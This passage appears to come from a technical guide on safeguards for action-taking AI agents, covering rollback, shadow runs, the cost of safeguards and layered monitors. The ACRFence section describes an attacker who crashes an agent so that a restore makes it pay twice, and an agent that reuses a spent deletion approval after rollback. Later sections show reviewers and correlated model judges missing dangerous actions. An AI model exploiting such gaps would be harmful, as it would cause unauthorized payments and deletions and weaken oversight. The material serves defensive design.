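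|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% | 78.7% |
| Start again with notes on the failures | 78.0% | 43.1% | 70.8% |
| Roll back with a summary | 87.8% | 51.2% | 83.1% |

In one task, the agent had to repair a software library and then make a catalogue that included six deliberately damaged files, without altering those files. Under all three strategies, an agent made a mistake around this step. The agent that carried on had overwritten the damaged files and couldn't recreate them exactly. The one that started again got the files back but lost its repairs each time, and failed after 26 restarts. The agent with rollback returned to the moment before it made the catalogue, corrected one setting and finished the task.

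The conditions were unusually good for rollback. The same program checked the work during the run and computed the final score, so it never accepted a bad result, and its messages helped the agent find the problem. Many of the tasks also involve operations that ordinary tools can't undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which another team designed, the agent completed only four more of the 89 tasks with rollback than by carrying on.

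The same experiment tested a guard model that could block any action before it ran. With GPT-5.4, adding the guard lowered success on MettleBench from 62.2% to 34.1%. The guard was a small model, and a better one might block fewer necessary actions, but the result is a reason to measure how much useful work a blocking check stops before adding it.

Guo and colleagues got Planarian's most striking result in video games, where they let an agent return to an earlier point whenever it died. Its score within 100 steps was 15 times as high in a Mario game and 1.4 times as high in both Flappy Bird and a simplified version of Minecraft. Death in a game is an unmistakable sign of failure, and a player who has to restart after each death sees little of a long level. Few office tasks signal failure so clearly or force the agent to start over. The team tested only three games, and part of the gain came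 from the pauses for saving, which changed the timing of play.

The agents in Yu and colleagues' experiments had no such clear signal, because the reviewer was the same model as the agent. They worked on simulated household chores, science tasks, and questions requiring web searches and files. Average success rose by 7.8 points with Qwen3-14B, 6.6 with DeepSeek-V3 and 4.6 with Qwen3.8-27B, compared with an agent that had no recovery method. Even a fallible reviewer helped, though the gains were much smaller than AgentRewind's on MettleBench, perhaps partly because the tasks differed.

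### Carrying lessons across a rollback

If the agent restarts from the same state with the same context, it is likely to make the same mistake as often as before. AgentRewind and the system by Yu and colleagues therefore both carry a written lesson into the next attempt. On the science tasks with DeepSeek-V3, rollback alone reached 69.4%, lessons alone 70.5%, and the two together 76.8%.

Carrying lessons from one attempt to the next makes the attempts depend on each other. Fresh retries of a task are independent, so a random mistake in the first attempt does not affect the second. If the agent draws a lesson from that mistake, the lesson carries the mistake into every later attempt, and the random error becomes systematic for the rest of the run.

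Suppose a fresh attempt succeeds half the time. After a first failure, the agent writes a lesson that is right in 70% of cases and wrong in 30%. A right lesson raises the success rate of each later attempt to 70%, and a wrong one lowers it to 10%. The second attempt then succeeds 52% of the time on average, slightly more often than a fresh one. But over six attempts,

chance that all fail, fresh retries = 0.5⁶ = 1.6%,

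chance that all fail, with the lesson = 0.5 × (0.7 × 0.3⁵ + 0.3 × 0.9⁵) = 8.9%.

The lesson helps on average and still makes complete failure more than five times as likely.

Yu and colleagues describe a run in which this happened. An agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop, but first picked up a hand towel. It could hold only one thing, so every later attempt to pick something up returned "Nothing happens." The reviewer concluded that the cloth could not be picked up, and recorded this as a fact. The fourth of nine rollbacks returned the agent to a point where its hand was empty, but it immediately picked up the towel again. Because of the recorded lesson, it kept avoiding the cloth until the run reached its limit of 100 steps.

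In another run, the agent found a recipe for mixing paper and red paint. According to an early lesson, its failures came from the name it used for the paper. Over 14 rollbacks, the agent tried 39 ways of referring to the paper and never tried to mix anything.

More cautious lessons reduce this danger. Yu and colleagues prompt their model to state the condition under which an action failed, such as "taking the cloth failed while holding a towel", and not to make general claims that something is impossible. The two failed runs show that the model doesn't always follow these instructions. A builder can also start one of the later attempts without any lessons, which restores some independence between attempts.

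### When fresh retries did better

*Returning to Development States* compared rollback with plain retries under an equal budget, and rollback performed much worse. One of its two authors works for Daytona, whose sandbox snapshots the experiment used, so the company had no obvious interest in a result unfavorable to rollback.

The agent used Claude Haiku 4.5 on five medium-difficulty Terminal-Bench tasks, with five runs per task and a million tokens per run. One method used the tokens for three attempts from scratch. The other made one attempt while saving snapshots of the whole machine, and if that failed, it started up to two new attempts from the most promising snapshots. Each new attempt began with the machine restored to its saved state but with an empty context. The tasks and procedure were fixed in advance.

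| Task | Fresh retries | Restored snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| git-multibranch | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| extract-elf | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| custom-memory-heap-crash | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| code-from-image | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| large-scale-text-editing | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Total | 17 of 25 | 6 of 25 |

The authors identify four causes:

1. **Divided budget.** The first attempt used up part of the tokens, and the restored ones often ran out before they finished a repair.
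2. **Wrong states that hold the agent.** A snapshot preserves mistakes as faithfully as progress. When it contained a plausible but wrong solution, the new attempt tended to go on editing that solution.
3. **Cost of taking over.** The new attempt had to work out what the machine contained and what the earlier one had been trying to do. One such attempt used about 190,000 tokens, while a successful fresh retry needed about 90,000.
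4. **Poor choice of snapshot.** The software looked for signs such as edited files and test runs, which show that the agent has been busy but not that it is on the right course.

The second cause is a form of shared error. Suppose a snapshot is sound with probability c, and an attempt that starts from a sound one succeeds with probability h. Attempts from an unsound snapshot all fail. Then

chance that at least one of two restored attempts succeeds = c(1 − (1 − h)²).

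With c = 0.5 and h = 0.8, this is 48%, and further attempts can't raise it above 50%. Two independent attempts that each succeed half the time have a 75% chance of at least one success. Returning to an earlier snapshot after two failures would help, because the agent might then avoid the shared mistake.

Snapshots did help on some tasks. In a follow-up on extract-elf, restored attempts rescued 67% of the runs whose first attempt had failed, but only 13% on another task, regex-log. The clearest success came on a task built for the study, in which a half-finished repair depended on a database outside the project's version-controlled files. Starting from a full snapshot solved it 4 times out of 5. Starting from scratch, or from a copy of only the changed program files, solved it 0 times out of 5 with the same number of tokens. However, the researchers had chosen a snapshot they knew to be sound,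 and choosing one is the hardest part of the problem.

A full snapshot had no advantage over a simpler copy when all the progress was in files. On extract-elf, all four runs that started from a saved list of file changes succeeded.

Differences in setup may explain why this study's results conflict with those of the AgentRewind experiments. AgentRewind kept the agent's conversation up to the checkpoint, told the agent which requirement it had failed, and set no token limit. The snapshot study did neither of the first two, limited tokens, and used a weaker model. It also had only five tasks, too few to show how often rollback does worse in general. A builder without a reliable checker should still start with fresh retries in a clean copy, and use rollback only for tasks where the early work takes a lot of work to repeat and is easy to verify.

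### Payments that happen twice after a restore

Restoring a checkpoint from before a payment erases the agent's memory of the payment without undoing it, so the agent may pay again. A unique reference number prevents a second payment only if the repeated request carries the same number. After a restore, a language model writes the request again, and if it also generates the reference number, the new number will be different.

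*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends Bob $500. The agent then contacts a service Bob controls to confirm receipt, and a faulty reply crashes the agent. The software automatically restores the checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent makes the transfer again with a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a new payment, and Bob has $1,000. Bob could cause the crash on purpose and repeat it. Each payment looks legitimate in the bank's records.

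The team tested this with the coding tool Claude Code, running Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. All ten restores led to a second payment, and none of ten runs without a restore did. This result is expected when a model invents a random reference number each time, so the small sample matters little. The team also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of problems with the side effects of tool calls, most often repeated calls, in all of them. None guaranteed that an outside action would happen exactly once.

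Restoring an agent's saved state can also restore permissions it has already used. In a second test, the agent had used a manager's one-time approval to delete a customer's data. After a rollback, it held the approval again, and an employee could direct it to delete a different customer's data. The second deletion succeeded in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the server kept a list of used approvals.

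The agent faces a similar choice when a payment request gets no reply. According to *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a retry is safe if the service promises to ignore a second request with the same reference number (an idempotency key), or if there is proof that the first request has ended without effect and can't take effect later. A search that finds no payment is not such proof, because the payment may still be in progress or too recent to appear.

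Models can fail to reuse the correct number. GPT-5.6 Luna reused it in all 40 decisions when the prompt contained no other. When the prompt also contained an invalid number labelled "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the correct one in only 10 of 40 decisions and sent the invalid one in 11. Two larger models in the same family made no mistakes. But Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment called Limbo, in which the first request took effect late. GPT-5.6 Sol duplicated the action in 65% of those cases and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 25%. None of the 432 repeated requests that kept the original number caused a duplicate.

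The remedies all take the decision away from the model:

- The surrounding software creates the reference number from facts that stay the same between attempts, such as the order number and the type of action. If a later attempt proposes a different amount under the same number, the software stops and asks a person.
- It records each outside action in a log that rollback never rewinds, once before sending the request and again when the reply arrives.
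- After a restore, it compares every new outside request with the log. If the agent has already done the same thing, the software returns the recorded reply without sending anything. If the request differs in a way that matters, such as the recipient, the software blocks it until someone approves it as a new action.
- The services that accept one-time approvals keep their own record of which ones they have used.

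Zheng and colleagues propose a version of the third remedy in which a model checks whether two requests mean the same thing, but they have not built it. The model could mistake a second, genuine $500 payment to Bob for a repeat, so payments need a more reliable identifier, such as an invoice number. Another system, Crab, already returns recorded replies after a restore, according to *Resume Means Resume* (2026).

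Reference numbers also expire. In Liu and colleagues' simulated service, the protection lasted 24 hours, so an agent restored from a two-day-old checkpoint could pay again even with the right number. A builder can test for these problems in a copy of the system connected to a test payment service. The builder stops the agent immediately after it sends a payment, restores the last checkpoint, lets the agent finish, and counts the payments. The builder does this twice, stopping the agent once before the reply arrives and once after.

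## Running the agent in shadow before letting it act

Tests in a copy cover only the cases somebody thought to include. Real customers write in two languages, attach photos of the wrong parcel and ask about orders they cancelled a year ago. In shadow execution, the agent works on these live cases, but the software records its actions instead of carrying them out, while a person or the existing system does the real work.

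Tesla described this practice in a letter that Automotive Testing Technology International reported in February 2018. Self-driving features ran in the background of customers' cars without moving the controls, and the company compared what the features would have done with what the drivers did. The letter included no error rates.

### Dry runs and limited releases

In a dry run, a tool reports what a command would change without changing anything. For example, Terraform, a program for managing cloud servers, has a "plan" command that lists the servers it would create, alter or delete. In a limited release, often called a canary, the agent carries out real actions on a small share of cases.

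| Method | Input | Do the agent's actions take effect? | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run | One command | No | Checking one action before committing it |
| Shadow execution | Live cases | No | Estimating how often the agent is wrong |
| Limited release | A small share of live cases | Yes | Finding out what the agent's actions lead to |

Not everyone uses these names the same way. In GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide to its agent workflows, "staged" mode is a dry run, and "shadow evaluation" means making real changes to a target outside the live system, which is closer to rehearsing in a copy.

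### Setting up a shadow run

For the refund agent, the procedure has five steps:

1. The software sends each new case to the shadow agent when a member of staff starts work on it.
2. The agent reads from the live system. The software intercepts every write and records the tool call with its arguments.
3. The agent works through each case several times, so the builder can measure how much its runs disagree on real traffic as well as on test tasks.
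4. The software records what the member of staff did and how the case ended.
5. A reviewer who doesn't know which refund came from the agent judges the cases where the two differ, and a random sample of those where they match.

In step 2, the agent should read the order before the member of staff pays the customer. Otherwise it will find that the customer already has the money and propose nothing. The agent's access keys should also be read-only, so that any write call the interceptor misses will fail.

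Nothing the shadow agent proposes may influence the real work. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) gives this rule a formal statement, for a controller that decides how much context and tool use an agent gets. If h is the history, x is the controller's input, and do(…) means that somebody sets the shadow action by force, then for every action a,

P(real action | h, x, do(shadow action = a)) = P(real action | h, x).

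The real and shadow actions may still often match, because both respond to the same case. A builder can test the rule in a copy of the system by replacing the proposals with random ones and checking that the real actions stay the same. Staff must not see the proposals either, since they might follow them.

Shadow execution therefore doesn't reduce the random error in any live decision. If the software instead compares the agent's proposed refund with the staff member's before payment and holds the money when they differ, the agent's proposal works as a second vote. That can prevent mistakes, but the records then no longer show how staff perform unaided.

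Shadow systems can have faults too. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes an automatic observer that reads a language-model system's output and flags fabricated content. The observer takes no other action, but its faults could occur in any shadow run. For about two months, its software tests added invented failures to its live history. Preview runs also saved their scores in the production record. The program that started the observer never loaded the setting for leaving shadow mode, so turning that setting on would have had no effect. For an agent that can act, the opposite fault is more worrying, where the switch is set to "shadow" but the agent's writes still go through.

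### Estimating errors from disagreements

When a member of staff disagrees with the agent, the agent is not always wrong. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a support agent whose suggestions human operators accepted or corrected. The operators saw the suggestions, so this was not a true shadow run. They accepted 91.7% of proposed chat transfers but only 50.8% of proposed messages. The team analysed 9,370 rejections and estimated that 37.2% came from operators' preferences or optional steps, so counting every rejection as a mistake would have greatly overstated the agent's error rate.

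The agent and the staff may also agree because they misread the policy in the same way, which only the reviewer's sample of matching cases can reveal. A high agreement rate is weak evidence of how the agent handles rare cases. In *Owner-Harm* (2026), a checker of agents' tool calls ran in shadow beside an existing set of rules and agreed with it on 99.47% of 30,204 calls. In nearly all of the other 161, the checker flagged a call that the rules had allowed. The developer reviewed a sample and judged the flags correct, but already knew the checker's verdicts.

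The same records can help set the thresholds for voting and abstention. If the software stores nine proposals for each case, the builder can calculate afterwards what the agent would have paid with a required lead of one, two or three votes. The builder needs many cases when the agent's accuracy is close to the required level. In the refund example, proposals with a three-vote lead are right 93.5% of the time, and the builder needs 91.7% to justify skipping a person's check. Even 500 shadow cases would give the builder only about an even chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the agent's accuracy is above 91.7%.

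### How many clean cases are enough

As with test runs, n independent cases without an error still allow an error rate of about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 300 clean cases, the error rate could therefore still be about 1%. Drug-safety specialists use this "rule of three" when a side effect doesn't appear in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. A few errors raise the bound, or the number of cases needed:

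| Errors found | Upper bound after 300 cases | Cases needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 300 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 475 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 630 |

The count includes only cases in which the agent proposed the action. An agent that hands every case to a person makes no wrong payments, but that doesn't show how often its payments would be wrong. If one case in fifty leads to a refund above $500, collecting 300 such refunds takes about 15,000 cases. Running each of 300 cases five times doesn't produce 1,500 independent cases, because a misreading of the policy would recur in all five runs.

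The bound also holds only if the reviewer finds every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before trusting a report that they found none. If the reviewer catches only a share s of errors, the bound becomes 3/(s × n), so 300 apparently clean cases give a bound of 2% if the reviewer misses half the errors.

The builder should choose the number of cases in advance. An agent with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of completing 300 cases without an error, so a builder who restarts the count after each error will eventually see a clean run, even without fixing anything.

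### After the agent would have acted differently

These calculations apply to the deployed agent only if it would meet the same inputs, and in a task with several steps it often wouldn't. For example, if an employee pays a refund immediately but the agent would first have asked for a photo of the damage, the record contains no photo or reply. The agent's next proposal is then based on a conversation it would not have had.

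If the agent departs from the record with probability d at each step that affects later inputs, then

chance that the recorded inputs still apply at step t = (1 − d)^(t − 1).

With d = 5%, this falls to 57% by step 12. Steps that only read data don't count, because the agent can make its own reads in the live system. The refund agent only reads until its last step, so its proposed payment comes from real inputs. An agent that exchanges messages with the customer before its last step loses this advantage.

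Leaving out the cases where the agent departed from the record understates its error rate, because those cases tend to be harder. If the agent errs in 1% of the 57% of cases that stay on the record and in 10% of the others, its true error rate is 4.9%, but counting only the cases that stay on the record gives 1%.

Research on self-driving cars shows that recorded and live tests can give very different results. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) compared how well driving models predicted the steering in recorded trips with how well they drove in a simulator. Of two models with the same prediction error, one could drive much better than the other. An average error doesn't distinguish between errors that vary from moment to moment, which may only make a car wobble, and a steady pull to one side, which takes it off the road.

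Shadow tests can predict live performance better when they use better measures. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published scores for systems tested both on recorded drives and in a simulator that responds to the car. For seven systems, the distance between the planned and recorded paths had a rank correlation of −0.36 with simulator driving scores, which is indistinguishable from no relation. For eight systems, a newer score that combines collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort had a rank correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.45 for its collision component alone. One system, SafeDrive, had the best collision score but fell from third place to fifth in the simulator, where it lost points for driving too slowly.

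This suggests that builders should judge a proposed action by its likely consequences rather than by how closely it resembles what staff did. But eight systems is a small sample, and a correct ranking doesn't show any system's error rate.

Divergence has several partial remedies. A reviewer can judge the first step that differs, and the software then returns the agent to the recorded history. This measures errors at single steps but not over whole tasks. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) acknowledges the same limit, because its test of a support agent scored one reply per request without continuing the conversation. The agent can also continue in a fork or a simulation, subject to the limits of those methods.

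*AI as an intervention* recommends combining medical shadow runs with off-policy evaluation, a statistical method that gives more weight to recorded cases in which the existing system happened to act as the new one would. The weight of a case is the product, over its steps, of

(chance that the agent takes the recorded action) / (chance that the existing system took it).

This method works poorly for long tasks. If staff choose the same action as the agent half the time at each of twelve steps, only about one recorded case in 4,096 matches the agent's choices at every step. The method also requires knowing how likely staff were to choose each action, and it can't assess an action they never take.

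### What shadow runs have found

Medical researchers call shadow execution a silent trial. It suits them because a model's prediction about a patient's kidney doesn't change the kidney, so divergence isn't a problem. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts a kidney obstruction in infants. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with the condition above one without it, was 0.90 in earlier tests but 0.50 on live patients, which is no better than guessing. The patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After the team corrected for this, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91.

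Shadow results are less informative about treatment. In *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing*, a language model's choices for 493 past hospital admissions matched a set of prescribing rules better than the doctors' choices did. The researchers warn that this doesn't show that the model is safer, because they didn't measure effects on patients.

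There is much less evidence on language-model agents that act. Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of whether a shadow phase makes such agents safer. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 language-model systems for running online services. Only two could change anything, and neither had a controlled test of its results in live service.

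Borovkov and colleagues come closest, with a controlled test of a later stage. Their agent first learned from records, then made suggestions, then acted alone when a second model was confident enough. In a comparison with about 15,500 customers per group, the agent handled 45% of sessions without help and cut operators' active time per customer from 227 to 139 seconds, with no detectable loss of quality. But both groups were tested after the earlier stages, so we can't tell from this test how much those stages contributed. People still had to approve the riskier actions.

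### Widening the agent's permissions

Builders have a motive to interpret shadow results favorably, so Wu wrote down the conditions for leaving shadow mode before looking at the data. No recurring false alarm could remain unfixed, the cost on quiet days had to be close to zero, and the observer had to have either caught a real problem or stayed quiet. The observer's first live run raised a false alarm about a repeated star rating, which Wu fixed that day, and the next 26 days were quiet. After leaving shadow mode, the observer raised no alarms in 12 recorded days. Wu reported its precision as undefined rather than 100%, because there were no alarms from which to calculate it.

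An acting agent needs to meet a stricter condition than silence, such as a maximum error rate for each type of irreversible action. Once it does, a limited release can test how customers and other systems respond, which shadow execution can't. If the true error rate is 1% and a wrong refund costs $60, letting the agent issue 300 refunds has an expected loss of $180. A limited release isn't acceptable for deleting the only copy of a customer's data, so a person should keep approving that action.

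A change of model, tools or refund policy makes the old count of clean cases unreliable. Zhao, Qian and colleagues recommend returning a system to shadow mode when its unsupported actions increase or the data it relies on changes. Developers should therefore keep the shadow setup working after release, so that a new version can run beside the old one before replacing it.

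## Working out which safeguards to pay for

A shop that knows how often its refund agent errs still has to decide how much to spend on preventing those errors. For each irreversible step, the builder can compare the loss a safeguard avoids with the safeguard's cost:

net benefit per case = (e₀ − e₁) × L − (samples + delay + reviewers' time + F/n).

Here e₀ and e₁ are the chances of a wrong action without and with the safeguard, and L is the loss from one wrong action. F is the cost of infrastructure over some period, and n is the number of cases in that period. A test copy of the shop's database that costs $2,000 a month adds $0.20 to each refund if the shop handles 10,000 a month, but $20 if it handles 100. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) similarly weighs the tokens a model judge uses against the expected loss from errors that cheaper coded checks miss.

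### The refund agent in dollars

Every price and rate in this example is an assumption:

- A wrong refund costs the shop $200, and a sample costs $0.05.
- The model misreads the policy in 5% of cases, and its samples are as accurate as in the earlier example.
- An independent check costs $0.50. It catches 60% of the wrong refunds left after voting and wrongly flags 5% of the right ones.
- A person costs $9 per case and makes no mistakes.

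| Design | Wrong refunds | Expected loss per case | Cost of samples, check and person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on one sample | 23.5% | $47.00 | $0.05 | $47.05 |
| Vote with a lead of three | 6.5% | $12.91 | $0.24 | $13.15 |
| Vote, then check, with flagged cases going to a person | 2.6% | $5.16 | $1.51 | $6.67 |
| A person decides every case | 0% | $0 | $9.00 | $9.00 |

Voting avoids $34 of expected loss for 19 cents of extra samples. Raising the required lead from three votes to four avoids another $2.17 for about 9 cents. At these prices, each further increase also saves more than it costs, up to a lead of six.

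The check prevents $7.75 in losses per case. It would prevent $28.20 if the agent acted on only one sample, so the builder has to value each safeguard with the others already in place.

To find the price at which human review pays, let h be the cost of a person's decision. The vote and the check cost $5.90 per case, including the remaining losses, plus h for the 8.6% of cases that the check flags. Having a person decide every case is cheaper when

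h < 5.90 + 0.086h, or h < $6.46.

At $5 a case, the shop should give every refund to a person if that person makes no mistakes. A person who gets 2% of refunds wrong adds $4 of expected loss per case, which lowers the break-even price to $2.46, less than the shop would be paying. If the person gets more than 3.2% wrong, giving them every refund wouldn't save money even if their work were free.

The earlier rule for abstaining assumed that the person makes no mistakes. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, allows for a fallible reviewer, which can be a stronger model or a person. If the reviewer is right with probability q, the agent should hand over a finished decision when its own chance of being right is below

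q − h/L.

With q = 0.99 and h = $9, the threshold is 94.5%. A refund that has only won the vote is right 93.5% of the time, so the agent should refer it to the person. If it has also passed the check, it is right 97.2% of the time, so the agent should pay it.

### Which assumption matters most

| Change to the assumptions | Loss after voting | Loss after voting and the check | A person for every case pays below |
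|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12.91 | $5.16 | $6.46 |
| A sample costs $0.50 | $12.91 | $5.16 | $8.81 |
| A wrong refund costs $100 | $6.45 | $2.58 | $3.63 |
| The model misreads the policy in 10% of cases | $22.74 | $9.10 | $11.08 |
| The check misses every misreading but catches 60% of other errors | $12.91 | $11.16 | $12.59 |

The last assumption matters most, because misreadings cause about 77% of the wrong refunds left after voting. A check that misses them avoids only $1.75 of loss per case. The builder can test the check by planting refunds that break the policy and counting how many it catches.

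The 60% may be optimistic for a check by another model. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts that a model had written. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of them, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the different model, so the improvement may come from the different model's ability rather than from combining two models. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which agents flagged 91% of explicit tool errors but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible, as a wrong refund usually does.

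An agent that finds an error in its own work may not fix it. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten command-line agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected. That is a reason to send a flagged refund to a person instead of back to the agent.

### When to skip the check

A check has value only if its result can change what the agent does. If the shop would pay a $3 refund whatever the check found, it wastes the $0.50 it spends on the check.

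Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that, as the cost of an error rises, the best choice can change from acting without checking, to checking first, to abstaining without checking. At that last stage, even a favourable result from an imperfect check would leave too much risk. At the assumed prices, the refund agent should act on the vote alone if a wrong refund costs less than about $33, run the check if it costs between $33 and $299, and pass the request straight to a person if it costs more.

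The team built software that chooses checks this way for agents acting on stored facts, such as a customer's address. In one set of simulated tasks, it spent 33.9% less on checks than a policy that did not adapt to each result, and no harmful actions got through under either policy. In a second set, it spent 21.3% less, but harmful actions got through in 7.9% of cases and the agent completed slightly fewer tasks.

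### What a person's approval is worth

Reading and deciding a case takes more care than approving an agent's proposal. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for permission. Only 13.6% rejected it, while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic sells the product, and people may take more care with their own projects. But if an employee caught only 13.6% of the wrong refunds that had passed the check, each approval would be worth at most $0.77.

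Asking for more approvals can make each one less reliable. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is reliable for 50 reviews and then tires. When the reviewer received all 125 proposed actions, 39% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 22% when the reviewer received 72% of the actions. This result depends on the assumed fatigue, so real reviewers may differ. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting each reviewer's load and planting known errors to measure how many the reviewer catches.

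When cases queue up, each review also makes everyone behind it wait longer. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this extra wait along with the reviewer's time. In its model, reviewers should therefore check only cases above a certain risk.

### What each design needs and what it leaves

| Design | What must be true | What multiplies the cost | Errors it removes | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting on the next action | Software can hold proposals back and match equivalent ones | Samples per voted step | Random mistakes in the final choice | Misreadings and earlier mistakes |
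| Simulation | The simulator can safely read the relevant data | Candidates × predictions × reads | Bad effects it can predict | Harm it can't predict, and misreadings |
| Rehearsal in copies | Software can copy everything the task changes | Complete attempts, plus upkeep of the copies | Random mistakes at any step | Mistakes common to all attempts |
| Rollback and retry | Software can restore the state, and a checker recognises failure | Snapshots and repeated work | Failures the checker detects | Bad results that pass, and effects outside the checkpoint |
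| Fixed rules in code | Somebody can write the policy as rules | Writing and upkeep, with almost no cost per case | Breaches of a written rule | Anything the rules don't cover |
| Holding the action | The action can wait, and something checks it meanwhile | Hours of delay | Errors that come to light during the hold | Errors nobody looks for |
| Shadow execution | Someone else does the real work | Cases × reviewing time | None directly, but it measures them before release | All, until the builder fixes them |
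| Review by a person | The reviewer has enough time and information | Cases × minutes per case | Errors the reviewer notices | Errors that look routine |

The upkeep a safeguard needs is easy to underestimate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls isolated environments safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability.

### Layers that fail together

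The usual argument for several layers is that their failure rates multiply, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes is true only if the failures are independent. Suppose a vote, a simulation and a judge each let through 10% of wrong refunds. If they fail independently, all three miss the same one 0.1% of the time. Now suppose all three use one model, and half of each layer's failures come from a misreading they have in common. Then

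chance that all three fail = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526³ ≈ 5.0%,

where 0.0526 is the chance of a separate failure that brings each layer's total to 10%. The true rate is fifty times the predicted one, and a fourth layer using the same model would leave it at 5.0%. A coded rule that misses 40% of wrong refunds, but fails independently of the model, would lower it to 2.0%.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this effect on 560 agent actions that a safeguard should block. A set of 174 coded rules missed 13.4% of them and a model judge missed 10.5%. Only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% predicted by multiplying the two rates. With two model judges that each missed 10.5%, 5.2% got past both, nearly five times the predicted 1.1%. Judges from different companies were hardly more independent.

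A layer's accuracy on its own did not predict how much it added to the others. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule set's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that three judges together had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the actions but caught a few that the judges had let through.

Rules cannot replace judges, though. The rules missed 53% of actions from areas they did not cover, and no attacker was trying to evade them. There was also too little data to prove that rules and judges fail independently. The figures of 1.3% and 5.2% count an action as caught even when a layer referred it to a person, who might then approve it.

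*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports similar dependence among nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges of the same accuracy.

A second check by the same model can still help if it has new information or a narrower task. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives the example of looking up a source to test one claim. A clearer policy may help every layer. Ron and colleagues traced many of the failures shared by their agent-written programs to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

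### Putting the layers in order

Cheap layers should generally come first. By a formula in *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), screening cases before a more expensive review saves money if

price of the screen < (1 − share of cases it passes on) × price of the review.

The refund check meets this condition, since $0.50 is less than 0.914 × $9, or $8.23. However, the reviewer never sees the errors that the screen lets through.

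For the refund agent, a sensible order is:

1. Coded rules discard proposals that break the written policy. If they do this before the vote, a wrong refund can't win by being the most common. Rules sometimes refuse a valid action, but *Look Before You Leap* (2026) points out that the agent can recover from a refusal.
2. The agent votes on the remaining proposals.
3. If the votes are split or the effects are uncertain, the agent simulates the action or rehearses it in a copy.
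4. A check that uses different information, such as the payment records, examines the winner.
5. A person decides the flagged cases.
6. The software holds the payment if useful information is still on its way.

Time limits rule out some of these layers. If a customer is waiting in a chat, the agent can run the rules and draw several samples in parallel, which takes about as long as one model call. A rehearsal may take twenty minutes, and a person may take hours. When samples are drawn one after another, each adds delay as well as cost. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) therefore includes a penalty for waiting in its method for deciding whether to query a model again.

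### The value of waiting

An agent that can postpone its last step doesn't have to choose yet between paying for a safeguard and refusing. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop land or preserve it. Development is permanent, while preserving the land for now keeps both options open until people know more about its value.

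A plain comparison averages the uncertain benefits of each choice and picks the larger average. Someone who waits can learn the true benefits first and then choose. If A and B are the later benefits of the two choices and E means the average, then

value of waiting = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]),

before subtracting the cost of the delay. It is never negative, because choosing with more information can't give a worse result on average. In 1994, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck analysed a firm deciding whether to build a factory before it knows the future price of its product. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the two approaches give the same formula. OECD's *Quasi-option value* cites later work that calls the two concepts related but distinct.

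Suppose that paying a correct refund is worth $10 to the shop, refusing is worth nothing, and a wrong refund still costs $200. A refund that has passed the vote and the check is right 97.2% of the time, so paying it now is worth

0.972 × $10 − 0.028 × $200 ≈ $4.07.

A plain comparison therefore favours paying at once. But if an overnight audit will reveal whether each refund is correct, the agent can wait and pay only the correct ones. That is worth $9.72 on average, $5.65 more than paying at once, so waiting is worthwhile if the delay costs less than $5.65 per customer. If the audit finds only half of the wrong refunds, waiting adds $2.82.

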